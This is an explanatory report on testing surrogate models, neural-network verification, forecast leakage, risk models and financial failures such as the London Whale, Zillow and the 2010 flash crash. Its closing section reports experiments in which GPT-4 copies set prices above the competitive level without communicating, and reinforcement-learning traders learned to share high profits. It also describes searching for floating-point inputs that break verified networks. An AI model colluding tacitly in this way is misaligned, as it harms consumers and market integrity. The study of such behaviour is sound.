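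The objection explains much of Zhang and colleagues' result but probably not all of it. HRES still did better when they tested cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record. A single temperature forecast from a learned model of the type they tested is likely to be too low on a day of record heat. Users who can work with probabilities now have good evidence for preferring the learned ensembles, at least for heat. However, Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and they don't rule out that the models extrapolate poorly. Many local heat records are also a milder test than Sun and colleagues' experiment, which removed strong tropical storms worldwide from the training data.

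Learned weather models can also underestimate extremes because of their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a Google model located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But the model tended to underestimate the storms' strongest winds, while the ensemble stayed within 10% on average. Most learned models train on data too coarse to contain a cyclone's peak winds, so even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would underestimate them. Alet and colleagues added records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data, and their model then forecast wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. This suggests that the underestimates came largely from the data.

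A model can also lose accuracy because its inputs change. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is used on. When ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that supplies its learned models' starting data, it had to adapt those models too. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the adapted versions did better with the new inputs than the old versions did, but some Arctic forecasts became worse than before the upgrade.

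### What a proof about a neural network covers

Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, but for small networks a computer can prove a statement about every input in a range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that the existing version looks up its advice in tables that take about 2 gigabytes, while a learned version needs about 3 megabytes. The learned version consists of 45 neural networks. Each takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action.

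Proof is possible because of how the networks calculate. Each of a network's 300 neurons adds up weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the output changes along a straight line, and a program can check a straight line at its ends. Take a tiny network with two neurons that calculates

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

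Proving that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 20 million takes only two checks. Up to *x* = 1, only the first neuron is positive, so *y* equals *x*. Above that, both are positive, so *y* is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1. With 300 neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and zero neurons. That is too many to check one by one, so the difficulty is ruling out most of them at once. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that could do this for prototype ACAS Xu networks.

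For ACAS Xu, the statements have the form "in this range of positions and speeds, the network does not advise an unnecessary turn". *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checked three of ten desired properties with another method and found that some of the networks violated them. A network that passes could still give bad advice in situations the properties don't cover. The white paper points out that the method handles only properties that engineers can write as linear combinations of the variables. "The aircraft never collide" is a much broader claim that also depends on whether the sensors report the right distance, what the other pilot does and how the aircraft responds to a series of instructions.

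Reluplex proves its results for exact numbers, but the network runs on a computer that rounds. Suppose the tiny network runs in 32-bit floating point and *x* is 16,777,218. The computer cannot store *x* − 1, which is 16,777,217, so it rounds it to 16,777,216. It then calculates *y* as 2, although the proof that *y* never exceeds 1 is correct for exact numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can search systematically for inputs like this. The result concerns neural-network verification in general and does not show that the ACAS Xu networks fail. A safe verifier has to allow for rounding in the software that will run the network.

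### Testing a surrogate before relying on it

Suppose an engineer trains a surrogate model to predict the peak stress in a metal bracket, using 2,000 simulations with loads of 1 to 10 kilonewtons and thicknesses of 4 to 12 millimetres. The specification should state those limits, but they aren't enough. If every heavy load in the training data was on a thick bracket, a load of 10 kilonewtons on a 4-millimetre bracket is within both limits but far from any training case. A program can detect this by measuring how far each new case is from the nearest training cases.

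She should next test how the model handles loads outside its training range. Randomly chosen test cases will mostly resemble the training data, so she would learn more by training a version without any load above 8 kilonewtons and testing it on loads from 8 to 10, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. If its errors rise sharply, she has reason to expect the same from the full model above 10. She should report these errors separately, along with the worst one, so that the average doesn't hide them.

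Physical laws provide a check on every prediction. If the surrogate also predicts the forces at the bracket's supports, these must balance the load. In a model of flow through a pipe, as much fluid must leave as enters, unless some is accumulating. A wrong model can still pass such a check, as one that always predicts no flow would. Forecasts that fail can also be useful. Sun and colleagues found that near the centre of strong cyclones, the winds and pressures in FourCastNet's forecasts violated a basic physical balance, even in the version that forecast the storms' strength fairly well.

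The engineer can then rerun some cases on a trusted solver, after refining its grid until its own error is small. If the surrogate's error stays within her limit on all of 300 randomly chosen brackets, she can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit on fewer than 1% of brackets of that kind. She should always rerun the bracket she intends to make, because a search through thousands of designs tends to select those whose stress the surrogate underestimates.

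Cases outside the valid range should go to the solver automatically. If 5% of 1,000 brackets need a 10-hour simulation, the solver runs for 500 hours instead of the 10,000 it would take to simulate them all. A controller that has to act every five minutes can't wait for the solver, so it needs a safe setting to use in the meantime.

The rule for switching from a surrogate to a physics-based model should not rely only on the surrogate's output. In the cyclone experiment, the model trained without strong storms forecast a moderate one, so a rule that called for a physics-based forecast whenever the prediction looked extreme would not have triggered. A rule based on the inputs would have worked once a storm's pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, because no tropical weather in the training data had pressure that low. A day earlier, the inputs were still within the training range, although the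 coming storm was not. To catch that case, forecasters have to keep running a physics-based model alongside the learned one, as ECMWF does.

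## Testing statistical forecasts and risk models

A bank that forecasts defaults or share prices has no trusted solver to fall back on, so it has to compare the model's forecasts with past outcomes. Four faults can make that comparison misleading:

- **Leakage:** the model has information during the test that it won't have in real use. Its performance drops on truly new cases.
- **Selection:** an analyst tries many models and keeps the luckiest. Its performance also drops on new cases, even if the data were clean.
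- **Underestimated tails and dependence:** the model makes large losses, or several losses at once, look too rare. This can stay hidden for years, until a loss occurs that the model treated as almost impossible.
- **Distribution shift:** the world changes after the test. The model's errors start to lean in one direction.

### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields that found leakage in a total of 294 papers. The latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields (Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*). Kapoor and Narayanan consider even this count a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look systematically often find leakage in most of the papers they sample (*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*).

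The count doesn't give an overall error rate. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and those 156 make up almost a quarter of the total. A review of brain imaging found problems in 18 of 122 papers.

Some leaks are obvious once somebody points them out. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Another claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its model on tissue images from patients in the training data.

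Test data can also leak into a model before training starts. In a simulation in the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman gave 50 imaginary patients 5,000 random measurements each and assigned them to two groups unrelated to the measurements. They picked the 100 measurements that best matched the groups across all 50 patients, and only then split the patients into training and test sets. Because the test patients' data had been used to choose the measurements, the model's test error rate averaged 3%, although it could do no better than guessing on new patients.

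Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that shared their full code and data and tested their models on separate cases. Four of these claimed that complex learned models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that uses the same kind of formula as the lending example. All four had leakage, and none of the other eight did. In one of the four, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, some inputs were stand-ins for the outcome.

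Researchers in this field usually score a model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case in which war broke out above a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

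Nine of the 12 papers also didn't report how uncertain their comparisons were. One model scored 0.85 on test data that contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. With so few wars, even a test without leakage can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

### Language models that remember the market

A back-test tests a trading or risk model on past data. Suppose an analyst asks a language model trained in 2024 whether to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia in January 2023, and gives it only news from before that date. The shares more than tripled that year, and the model's training text probably included reports of the rise. Splitting the analyst's own data by date doesn't remove that information from the training text. Telling the model to ignore later events isn't reliable either, because it may not be able to separate memory from reasoning.

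A model that has memorized even a small part of its test data can appear to forecast well. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, and analysts usually state it per year. Suppose a model bets each day on whether a share will rise or fall, with gains and losses of equal size. If it has memorized the right answer for one day in ten and guesses on the others, it is right 55% of the time. Over 250 trading days, that gives a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6, higher than many funds achieve, even though the model can't predict anything.

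Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to remove the effect of a language model's memory of past prices without retraining the model. Their method searches for a prompt that brings out what the model remembers, then reduces the influence of that memory on its answers. They tested five fairly small language models on five very large companies. For the model that changed most, the correction cut the average return on past data by 67.1%.

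A correction like this might also remove sound reasoning. To check, the researchers used data from 2025, where memory should have helped little. The three larger models' Sharpe ratios stayed within 0.10 of their uncorrected values on average, so the correction seems to have removed mostly memory. The effect may be smaller for companies that the training text rarely mentions.

Another common leak is survivorship bias, which comes from testing a strategy only on companies that still exist. If 90 shares gain 10% and 10 become worthless, the average return is −1%, but an analyst who leaves out the bankrupt companies will calculate 10%. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites earlier work, FINSABER, in which much of the apparent advantage of language-model strategies disappeared after the researchers controlled for survivorship bias and knowledge of the future.

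Knowledge from training doesn't always improve a back-test. In an early study of GPT's judgements of news headlines, Glasserman and Lin found that trades based on those judgements did better on past data when they removed company names from the headlines. They concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its judgement of the news, and that this hurt the results more than its memory of past events helped.

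The cleanest test uses only dates after the model's training data end. For a new model, that period may be only a few months, which is far too short to measure skill, as the trading contests showed.

### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 trading strategies on one year of clean data, and none has any real advantage. If a strategy's daily returns average zero in the long run and have a standard deviation of *σ*, their average over 250 days will have a standard deviation of *σ*/√250. The yearly Sharpe ratio is √250 times that average, divided by *σ*. Each strategy's measured Sharpe ratio is therefore in effect a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

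Let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one draw is below *x*. If the strategies are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are below *x* is Φ(*x*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals one half when Φ(*x*) is 0.99931, or *x* = 3.20, so half the time the best strategy will show a Sharpe ratio above 3.2. The expected maximum is slightly higher, because the best result can be far above 3.2 but is rarely far below it. With *φ*(*x*) as the height of the bell curve at *x*,

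expected maximum = ∫ *x* × 1000 *φ*(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹⁹⁹ d*x* ≈ 3.24.

If the best strategy's returns had a standard deviation of 10% a year, it would appear to have beaten the safe investment by 32%, but its expected advantage the next year would be zero.

Lengthening the test lowers the expected maximum Sharpe ratio more than testing fewer strategies does. Over five years, the standard deviation of each measured ratio falls to 1/√5, and the expected maximum falls in proportion.

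| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 |

Real strategies are often variations on one idea, so their results are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, each result is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and only the individual parts differ between strategies. The expected maximum becomes √(1 − *ρ*) × 3.24, which is 2.29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.02 for 0.9. But the shared part can make every strategy look good at once. With a correlation of 0.9, the best strategy would still show a Sharpe ratio above 2 about 15% of the time.

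Bailey and López de Prado proposed a remedy in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). Instead of asking whether a Sharpe ratio is above zero, the analyst asks whether it is above the best she should expect from that many worthless trials. For *N* independent trials they approximate this benchmark as

*S*₀ = *s* × [(1 − *γ*) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))],

where *s* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials, *γ* is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

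Φ( (*S* − *S*₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃*S* + (*g*₄ − 1)*S*²/4) ),

where *S* is the measured ratio per period, *T* is the number of periods, *g*₃ is the skewness of the returns (how lopsided they are) and *g*₄ is their kurtosis (how often they are extreme, with 3 for a bell curve). The result is a confidence level between 0 and 1.

An analyst has a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.24, based on one year of normally distributed returns. If it was the only strategy she tried, she can be 99.9% confident that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero. After deflating for the number of strategies tried, her confidence falls to 95% if it was the best of ten, and to about 50%, which is no evidence of skill, if it was the best of 1,000.

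The formula needs a complete count of trials, including those the analyst abandoned. An agent that writes and tests strategies can run thousands overnight, so the software should log every run automatically. Keeping some data back for a final test also works, but only if the analyst uses it sparingly. A worthless strategy has a 2.3% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 2 in a one-year final test. If the analyst tests 30 independent worthless strategies this way, the chance that at least one passes is 50%.

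### Losses that look almost impossible

Value at risk (VaR) is a standard measure of how much a portfolio could lose. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 95% level is $16 million, its losses should exceed that amount on only 5% of days. VaR does not measure how far losses will exceed $16 million on those days.

Suppose a portfolio's daily results have a standard deviation of $10 million. If they follow the bell curve, the 95% VaR is $16.4 million. If they follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation but with more extreme days, the 95% VaR is $15.1 million, so the riskier portfolio looks slightly safer. But a loss of more than $50 million should happen about once in 14,000 years under the bell curve and about once in four years under the t distribution. A test that only counts how often losses exceed the 95% VaR would barely distinguish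 the two.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's chief investment office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades, which were so large that other traders called the person behind them the "London Whale". The office had adopted a new VaR model that January, a conventional statistical model that ran on spreadsheets and used no AI.

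The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that one spreadsheet had miscalculated relative changes in hazard rates, which measure how likely a company is to default. The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet gave a change of 0.2/4.2, or 4.8%, instead of 0.2/2.1, or 9.5%. Halving every change also halved the measured volatility.

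The task force concluded that the error probably lowered VaR but couldn't say by how much, because it didn't know whether the error affected every instrument, and changes in correlation would have offset part of the effect. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the office's VaR for the first quarter of 2012 was $67 million under the new method and $129 million under the old one. This fall of almost half can't be attributed to the spreadsheet alone, because the new method differed in other ways too, and both methods had given $60 million for the first quarter of 2011.

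A thorough back-test should catch a VaR that is too low by half. If returns follow a bell curve, losses would exceed it on about 51 of the 250 trading days in a year, instead of the expected 12 or 13. The task force found that the bank's model reviewers had required only limited back-testing and hadn't analysed the results well enough. The employee who ran the model also reported to the person who had created it. When an earlier error was found, staff treated it as a one-off.

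The model was only one of several causes. Under new capital rules, the bank wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure of its holdings that counts riskier ones more heavily. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss* says the bank blamed the loss on a misguided plan for doing this and a series of management failures. Selling the existing positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought others meant to offset them. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. The new VaR model ended a breach of the office's VaR limit just as the traders were expanding the portfolio.

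The Senate investigators also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The traders chose favorable values for their positions, and the SEC found that the unit responsible for checking those values was ineffective. With a correct spreadsheet, managers would have had one less reassuring number, but they had many other warnings.

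### Moody's coding error and the Gaussian copula

The rating agency Moody's used a model to rate constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), which investors began buying in 2006. A CPDO used investors' money to back insurance against corporate defaults. After a loss, its rules required it to insure more debt to recover the money.

Some rated financial products resemble doubling a bet after every loss. Someone who starts with $1 on a fair coin and can afford ten bets will nearly always finish $1 ahead, but she has one chance in 1,024 of losing $1,023. If the true chance of losing each bet is 55% instead of 50%, that loss is 2.6 times as likely. A rating for such a product depends almost entirely on rare events, so small mistakes in the model matter a great deal.

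In early 2007 a Moody's analyst found a coding error in the model. The SEC reported in 2010 that the error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, the steps on a rating scale, for some of these products. After the discovery, a rating committee in Europe voted against changing the ratings, partly because its members worried about the agency's reputation. The Financial Times made the error public in May 2008. The code was conventional. As at AXA Rosenberg, people who knew about a programming error decided to keep it quiet.

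The ratings would have been unreliable even if the code had been correct. An Australian court found another agency, Standard & Poor's, negligent for giving its top rating to a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) on which local councils lost most of the money they had invested. The agency had relied on a volatility figure from the bank that created the product, and had not checked it properly.

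Ratings of mortgage-backed products also depended on how often borrowers would default together. Many analysts used the Gaussian copula, a formula that combines the separate default chances of many borrowers into a joint one. In a simple version, each borrower's score combines a shared part, which represents the economy, and an individual part. The borrower defaults if the score is low enough. The correlation *ρ* sets how much the shared part counts.

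Suppose a pool contains thousands of equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and an investor loses money only if more than 20% of them default. The chance of a loss is 0.4% with a correlation of 0.1 and 4.3% with a correlation of 0.3. That is about 12 times as high, although no individual loan is riskier.

The journalist Felix Salmon blamed the copula for the 2008 financial crisis in a Wired article, *Recipe for Disaster* (2009). He argued that it reduced a complicated dependence to one number, which analysts took from market prices while house prices were rising. Mathematicians also object that the formula gives the most extreme joint defaults a lower probability than they seem to have in practice.

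Others think this blames the formula too much. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who had built and used these models, and reported in 2014 that many knew the copula's weaknesses well. They kept using it partly because other banks and their own accountants did.

Wrong default rates could also have caused enormous losses, even if the correlation had been right. In the example, if the correlation really is 0.1 but each loan has a 15% chance of default instead of 5%, the investor's chance of a loss rises from 0.4% to 23%, a much larger increase than from tripling the correlation. The copula also doesn't explain why lenders relaxed their standards, or why banks kept so many of these products and paid for them with short-term loans. It seems fair to say that the copula made some products look safer than they were, but not that it caused the crisis.

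### Zillow's home-buying losses

From 2018 the property website Zillow bought homes directly from their owners, made small repairs and resold them. Its learned models estimated what each home would sell for several months later, and those estimates helped to set the offers. Staff also took part in pricing, so the purchases were not fully automated.

In its results for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought many of them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had yet to buy, most of which were already under contract. It closed its home-buying business and announced plans to cut about a quarter of its workforce. The business lost $881 million before tax that year.

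Two faults probably reinforced each other. House prices had been rising unusually fast and then slowed, which is a distribution shift for a model trained on earlier months. Selection also mattered, because owners tend to accept offers that are too high.

Suppose a company offers to buy homes at its estimates of their resale prices. Each home will resell for $400,000, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Owners accept any offer above the resale price, so the company buys half the homes and overpays by $16,000 on average. If the market slows and the estimates become $12,000 too high on average, owners accept 73% of the offers and the average overpayment rises to $21,200. The total overpayment per 1,000 offers grows from $8 million to $15.4 million. A real buyer would lower its offers to allow for owners accepting only the high ones, but the slowdown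 would increase its overpayments before it could measure the change.

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. It therefore didn't yet know the resale price of most of the homes it had bought. A manager who saw only the number of purchases might have taken the increase for success.

In its filings, the company attributed the write-down to paying too much for homes, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Both statements are evidence of a forecasting failure. But managers chose how fast to expand, how many homes to hold and how small a margin to accept, and these choices determined how much a given error would cost. Press reports and a shareholder lawsuit have also alleged that managers raised offers above the model's figures to win more homes. If so, some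 of the overpayment was not due to model error. Closing the business was also a choice. Barton told investors that the company could have adjusted its models and carried on, but he expected similar surprises in future.

Zillow's larger rival Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter and reported a gross profit of $202 million, which suggests that the slowdown alone didn't make losses inevitable. But a year later, Opendoor wrote down the value of its homes by $573 million in one quarter.

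### A validation sequence

The order of the checks matters because data leakage makes every later result meaningless, and more careful testing on the same data can't fix a result chosen from hundreds of trials. The people responsible should write down the conditions for stopping before they see any results. Someone who doesn't report to the model's creator should carry out the checks.

| Check | Evidence that should stop deployment |
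|---|---|
| List when each input becomes available, and answer the 21 questions about leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan provide | Nobody can show that an input will exist when the model has to decide |
| Split the data by date, and keep each person or company on one side of the split | The model's advantage disappears under the stricter split |
| For a language model, test only on events after its training data end | The model does well only on events it could have read about |
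| Compare the model with a simple one and calculate the uncertainty | The confidence interval for the difference includes zero |
| Count every trial and calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio or an equivalent | The log is incomplete, or the confidence is below the level set in advance |
| Have a second person rebuild the calculation from the specification | The two versions disagree and nobody can explain why |
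| Recalculate losses with fatter tails, higher correlations and higher default rates | A plausible scenario produces a loss the organisation can't survive |
| Run the model on live cases without acting on its output | Losses exceed the model's limits too often, or its errors lean one way |

Some thresholds follow from simple statistics. If a 95% VaR is right and the days are independent, there is only about a 3% chance that losses will exceed it on 20 or more days out of 250, so 20 days is a good reason to stop and investigate. For house prices, if individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 5%, the average of 100 errors has a standard error of 0.5%. An average overestimate of 3% would then be too large to put down to chance. In a falling market the errors share a cause, so 100 sales provide less information than 100 independent errors would, but errors that are consistently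 in one direction are still the warning sign to look for.

The live trial has to last long enough for outcomes to be known. A bank can't know for three years whether all its three-year loans will be repaid, so it has to watch for earlier signs, such as missed payments in the first six months. It then has to compare these with the same signs on older loans that the model would have given the same score.

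## Looking for errors that many systems share

A model can pass every test of its own forecasts and still be wrong at the same time as thousands of others, because its past record shows how often it errs but not whether its errors coincide with theirs.

A small error can grow into a large one in three ways. Many systems may rely on the same source, such as a language model, data feed or code library. An action based on the error may move a price, leading other systems to act and move the price again. Or people may use a wrong result in further work.

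### How much of the error averages out

Suppose 100 banks have each lent $1 billion. Each bank forecasts the share of its loans that will default, and its error has a standard deviation *σ* of 2 percentage points. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so the average error should be smaller. To find the variance of the average of *n* errors, one adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*². If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the result is

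[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*.

The last column of the table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between banks' errors | Standard deviation of the average, relative to one bank's | Typical error on $100 billion of loans | Chance that the average forecast is at least 2 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $0.2 billion | Practically zero |
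| 0.1 | 33% | $0.7 billion | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 55% | $1.1 billion | 3.6% |
| 0.6 | 78% | $1.6 billion | 9.9% |

No individual bank would notice the difference between the rows, because its own forecasts are equally accurate in all of them.

Feedback can enlarge an error further. Suppose ten funds hold the same shares. One sells if the price falls by 5%, the next if it falls by 6%, and so on up to 14%. A false report pushes the price down by 5%, so the first fund sells. If each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.8 percentage points, the fall stops at 5.8%, too small to make the second fund sell. If each sale lowers it by 1.2 points, the fall reaches 6.2%, so the second fund sells. That takes the fall to 7.4%, and the third fund sells. Eventually all ten sell, and the price falls by 17% in total.

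### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several American hedge funds that chose shares by computer had their worst losses ever. The wider stock market rose on two of the worst days.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. It lost 1.16% on 7 August, 2.83% on the 8th and 2.86% on the 9th, then gained 5.92% on the 10th. With the borrowing they thought plausible for such funds, these losses and gains are four times as large. A fund that borrowed this much and kept its full positions all week would have lost about 7%, while one that sold everything on the evening of Thursday the 9th would have lost 25%.

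Khandani and Lo propose that one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because it had lost money elsewhere and faced a margin call. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned. To close its bets against other shares, it had to buy them, which raised their prices, and the similar funds had bet against those shares too. Those funds lost on both sides and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The rebound on the Friday fits this account, since prices would not have recovered so fast if the companies had become less valuable.

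This remains an inference from simulated trades. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo found signs that funds had been selling since July, and that firms which normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily stopped doing so on 8 August.

The case combines a common source of error with feedback through prices. The funds kept their models secret, but many had built them from the same data and published research, and so held similar shares. The models were conventional statistical ones, so the episode is not direct evidence about modern AI, but it shows that a strategy can lose heavily because others are using it too. Goldman Sachs' finance chief said that his bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which under a bell curve should almost never happen. A risk model fitted to calmer years contained no information about the danger of many funds holding similar shares.

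### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A few shares briefly traded at one cent, and others at $100,000.

The two main market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings that September. They focused on a fund company that began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company had set its execution program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

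All this activity raised the volume, so the program sold more. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, though no new buyer has arrived. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of the same size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

The regulators also reported that many firms trading individual shares had set their programs to pause when prices moved sharply, in case the data were faulty. That was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, few buyers were left. The fall in futures ended after the exchange stopped trading for five seconds.

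Others think the report put too much weight on one seller. The exchange, CME, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund had sold more than half of them while prices were rising again. In 2019 Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that the market became fragile because cross-market arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned, had broken down. American authorities also prosecuted a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues reported in 2017 that the high-frequency traders had not changed their behaviour as prices fell, which makes them an unlikely trigger.

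Whichever of these accounts is right, the main mechanism was feedback, which did not require a shared forecasting error. The execution program followed a fixed rule and was not modern AI, but an AI agent that measured its progress by trading volume could make the same mistake.

### What central banks have concluded about AI

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for threats to the whole British financial system. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (1 April 2026) found little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. It found little sign of advanced AI in lending, insurance underwriting or core trading. Firms considered such systems too hard to interpret and predict. But the committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". It thought firms might go too far in using agents,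 because a firm that gains from using one doesn't bear the full cost if the market becomes more prone to sudden falls.

By June the Bank had given more detail on how such a fall might happen. In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

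Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in late November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, as it had in April. The committee also warned that widespread use could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, even if every agent did what its owner intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) now places more weight on common technologies and providers, and on incidents that showed how hard it is to control groups of agents.

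The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on suppliers. In October 2025 it proposed indicators for monitoring AI and examined financial firms' reliance on a few providers (Financial Stability Board, 2025). Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, listed frontier AI and growing leverage among the main risks in a letter to G20 ministers on 31 August 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). The combination matters because leverage forced funds to sell in 2007.

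A paper from the San Francisco Fed, part of the American central bank, warns that "model monocultures" could make the financial system more vulnerable. CNA's commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* cites the paper to support a different complaint. Its writer, a hydrologist with no trading experience, used an AI coding tool to build a system that trades on prediction markets without supervision. He argues that the FPC is monitoring regulated firms while thousands of people like him, whom nobody counts, run agents on the same few language models.

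He has found a real gap in the evidence, because surveys of banks don't cover what hobbyists do. But his claim that a $10,000 bot adds as much correlation risk as a $10 million one can't be right, since the larger one moves prices far more. He also reports that AI agents operate over 30% of the wallets on one prediction market, but that doesn't show how much of the money they control there, let alone in the government bond market.

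The FPC's finding is also limited to advanced AI, such as language models and agents. Banks have used simpler learned models for credit decisions for years, and ordinary statistics were enough for the funds of 2007 to fail together.

### Experiments with AI traders

Language models seem no more likely than people to follow a crowd. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by repeating a well-known experiment done with professional traders. Participants take turns deciding whether to buy or sell an asset. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. A participant who buys because others have bought, even though her own clue suggests selling, is herding.

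The models relied mainly on their own clues. They made the rational choice in between roughly 60% and almost all of the cases, depending on the model, compared with about half for the professionals. But the researchers could induce the models to herd when herding was profitable by explicitly guiding them towards maximising profit. Firms that buy the same trading product could therefore start to herd after its supplier changes one sentence in the prompt.

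Experiments on bubbles have had similarly mixed results. A team including the economist Colin Camerer had language models trade an asset with a known value, in a market design that reliably produces bubbles and crashes among people. Some markets contained copies of one model and others a mixture of models. Prices mostly stayed near the asset's value, but the models' strategies varied less than people's do. Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a market in which some agents were told to look for undervalued shares and others to follow trends. The agents followed their instructions, and bubbles appeared. A model that seldom starts a bubble by itself can still produce one when its user tells it to buy as prices rise.

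Programs can also coordinate without communicating. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and was instructed to pursue long-run profit. The two settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. That experiment simulated shop pricing, but Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a comparable result in simulated financial trading. Their trading programs used reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and learned to trade less aggressively and share high profits.

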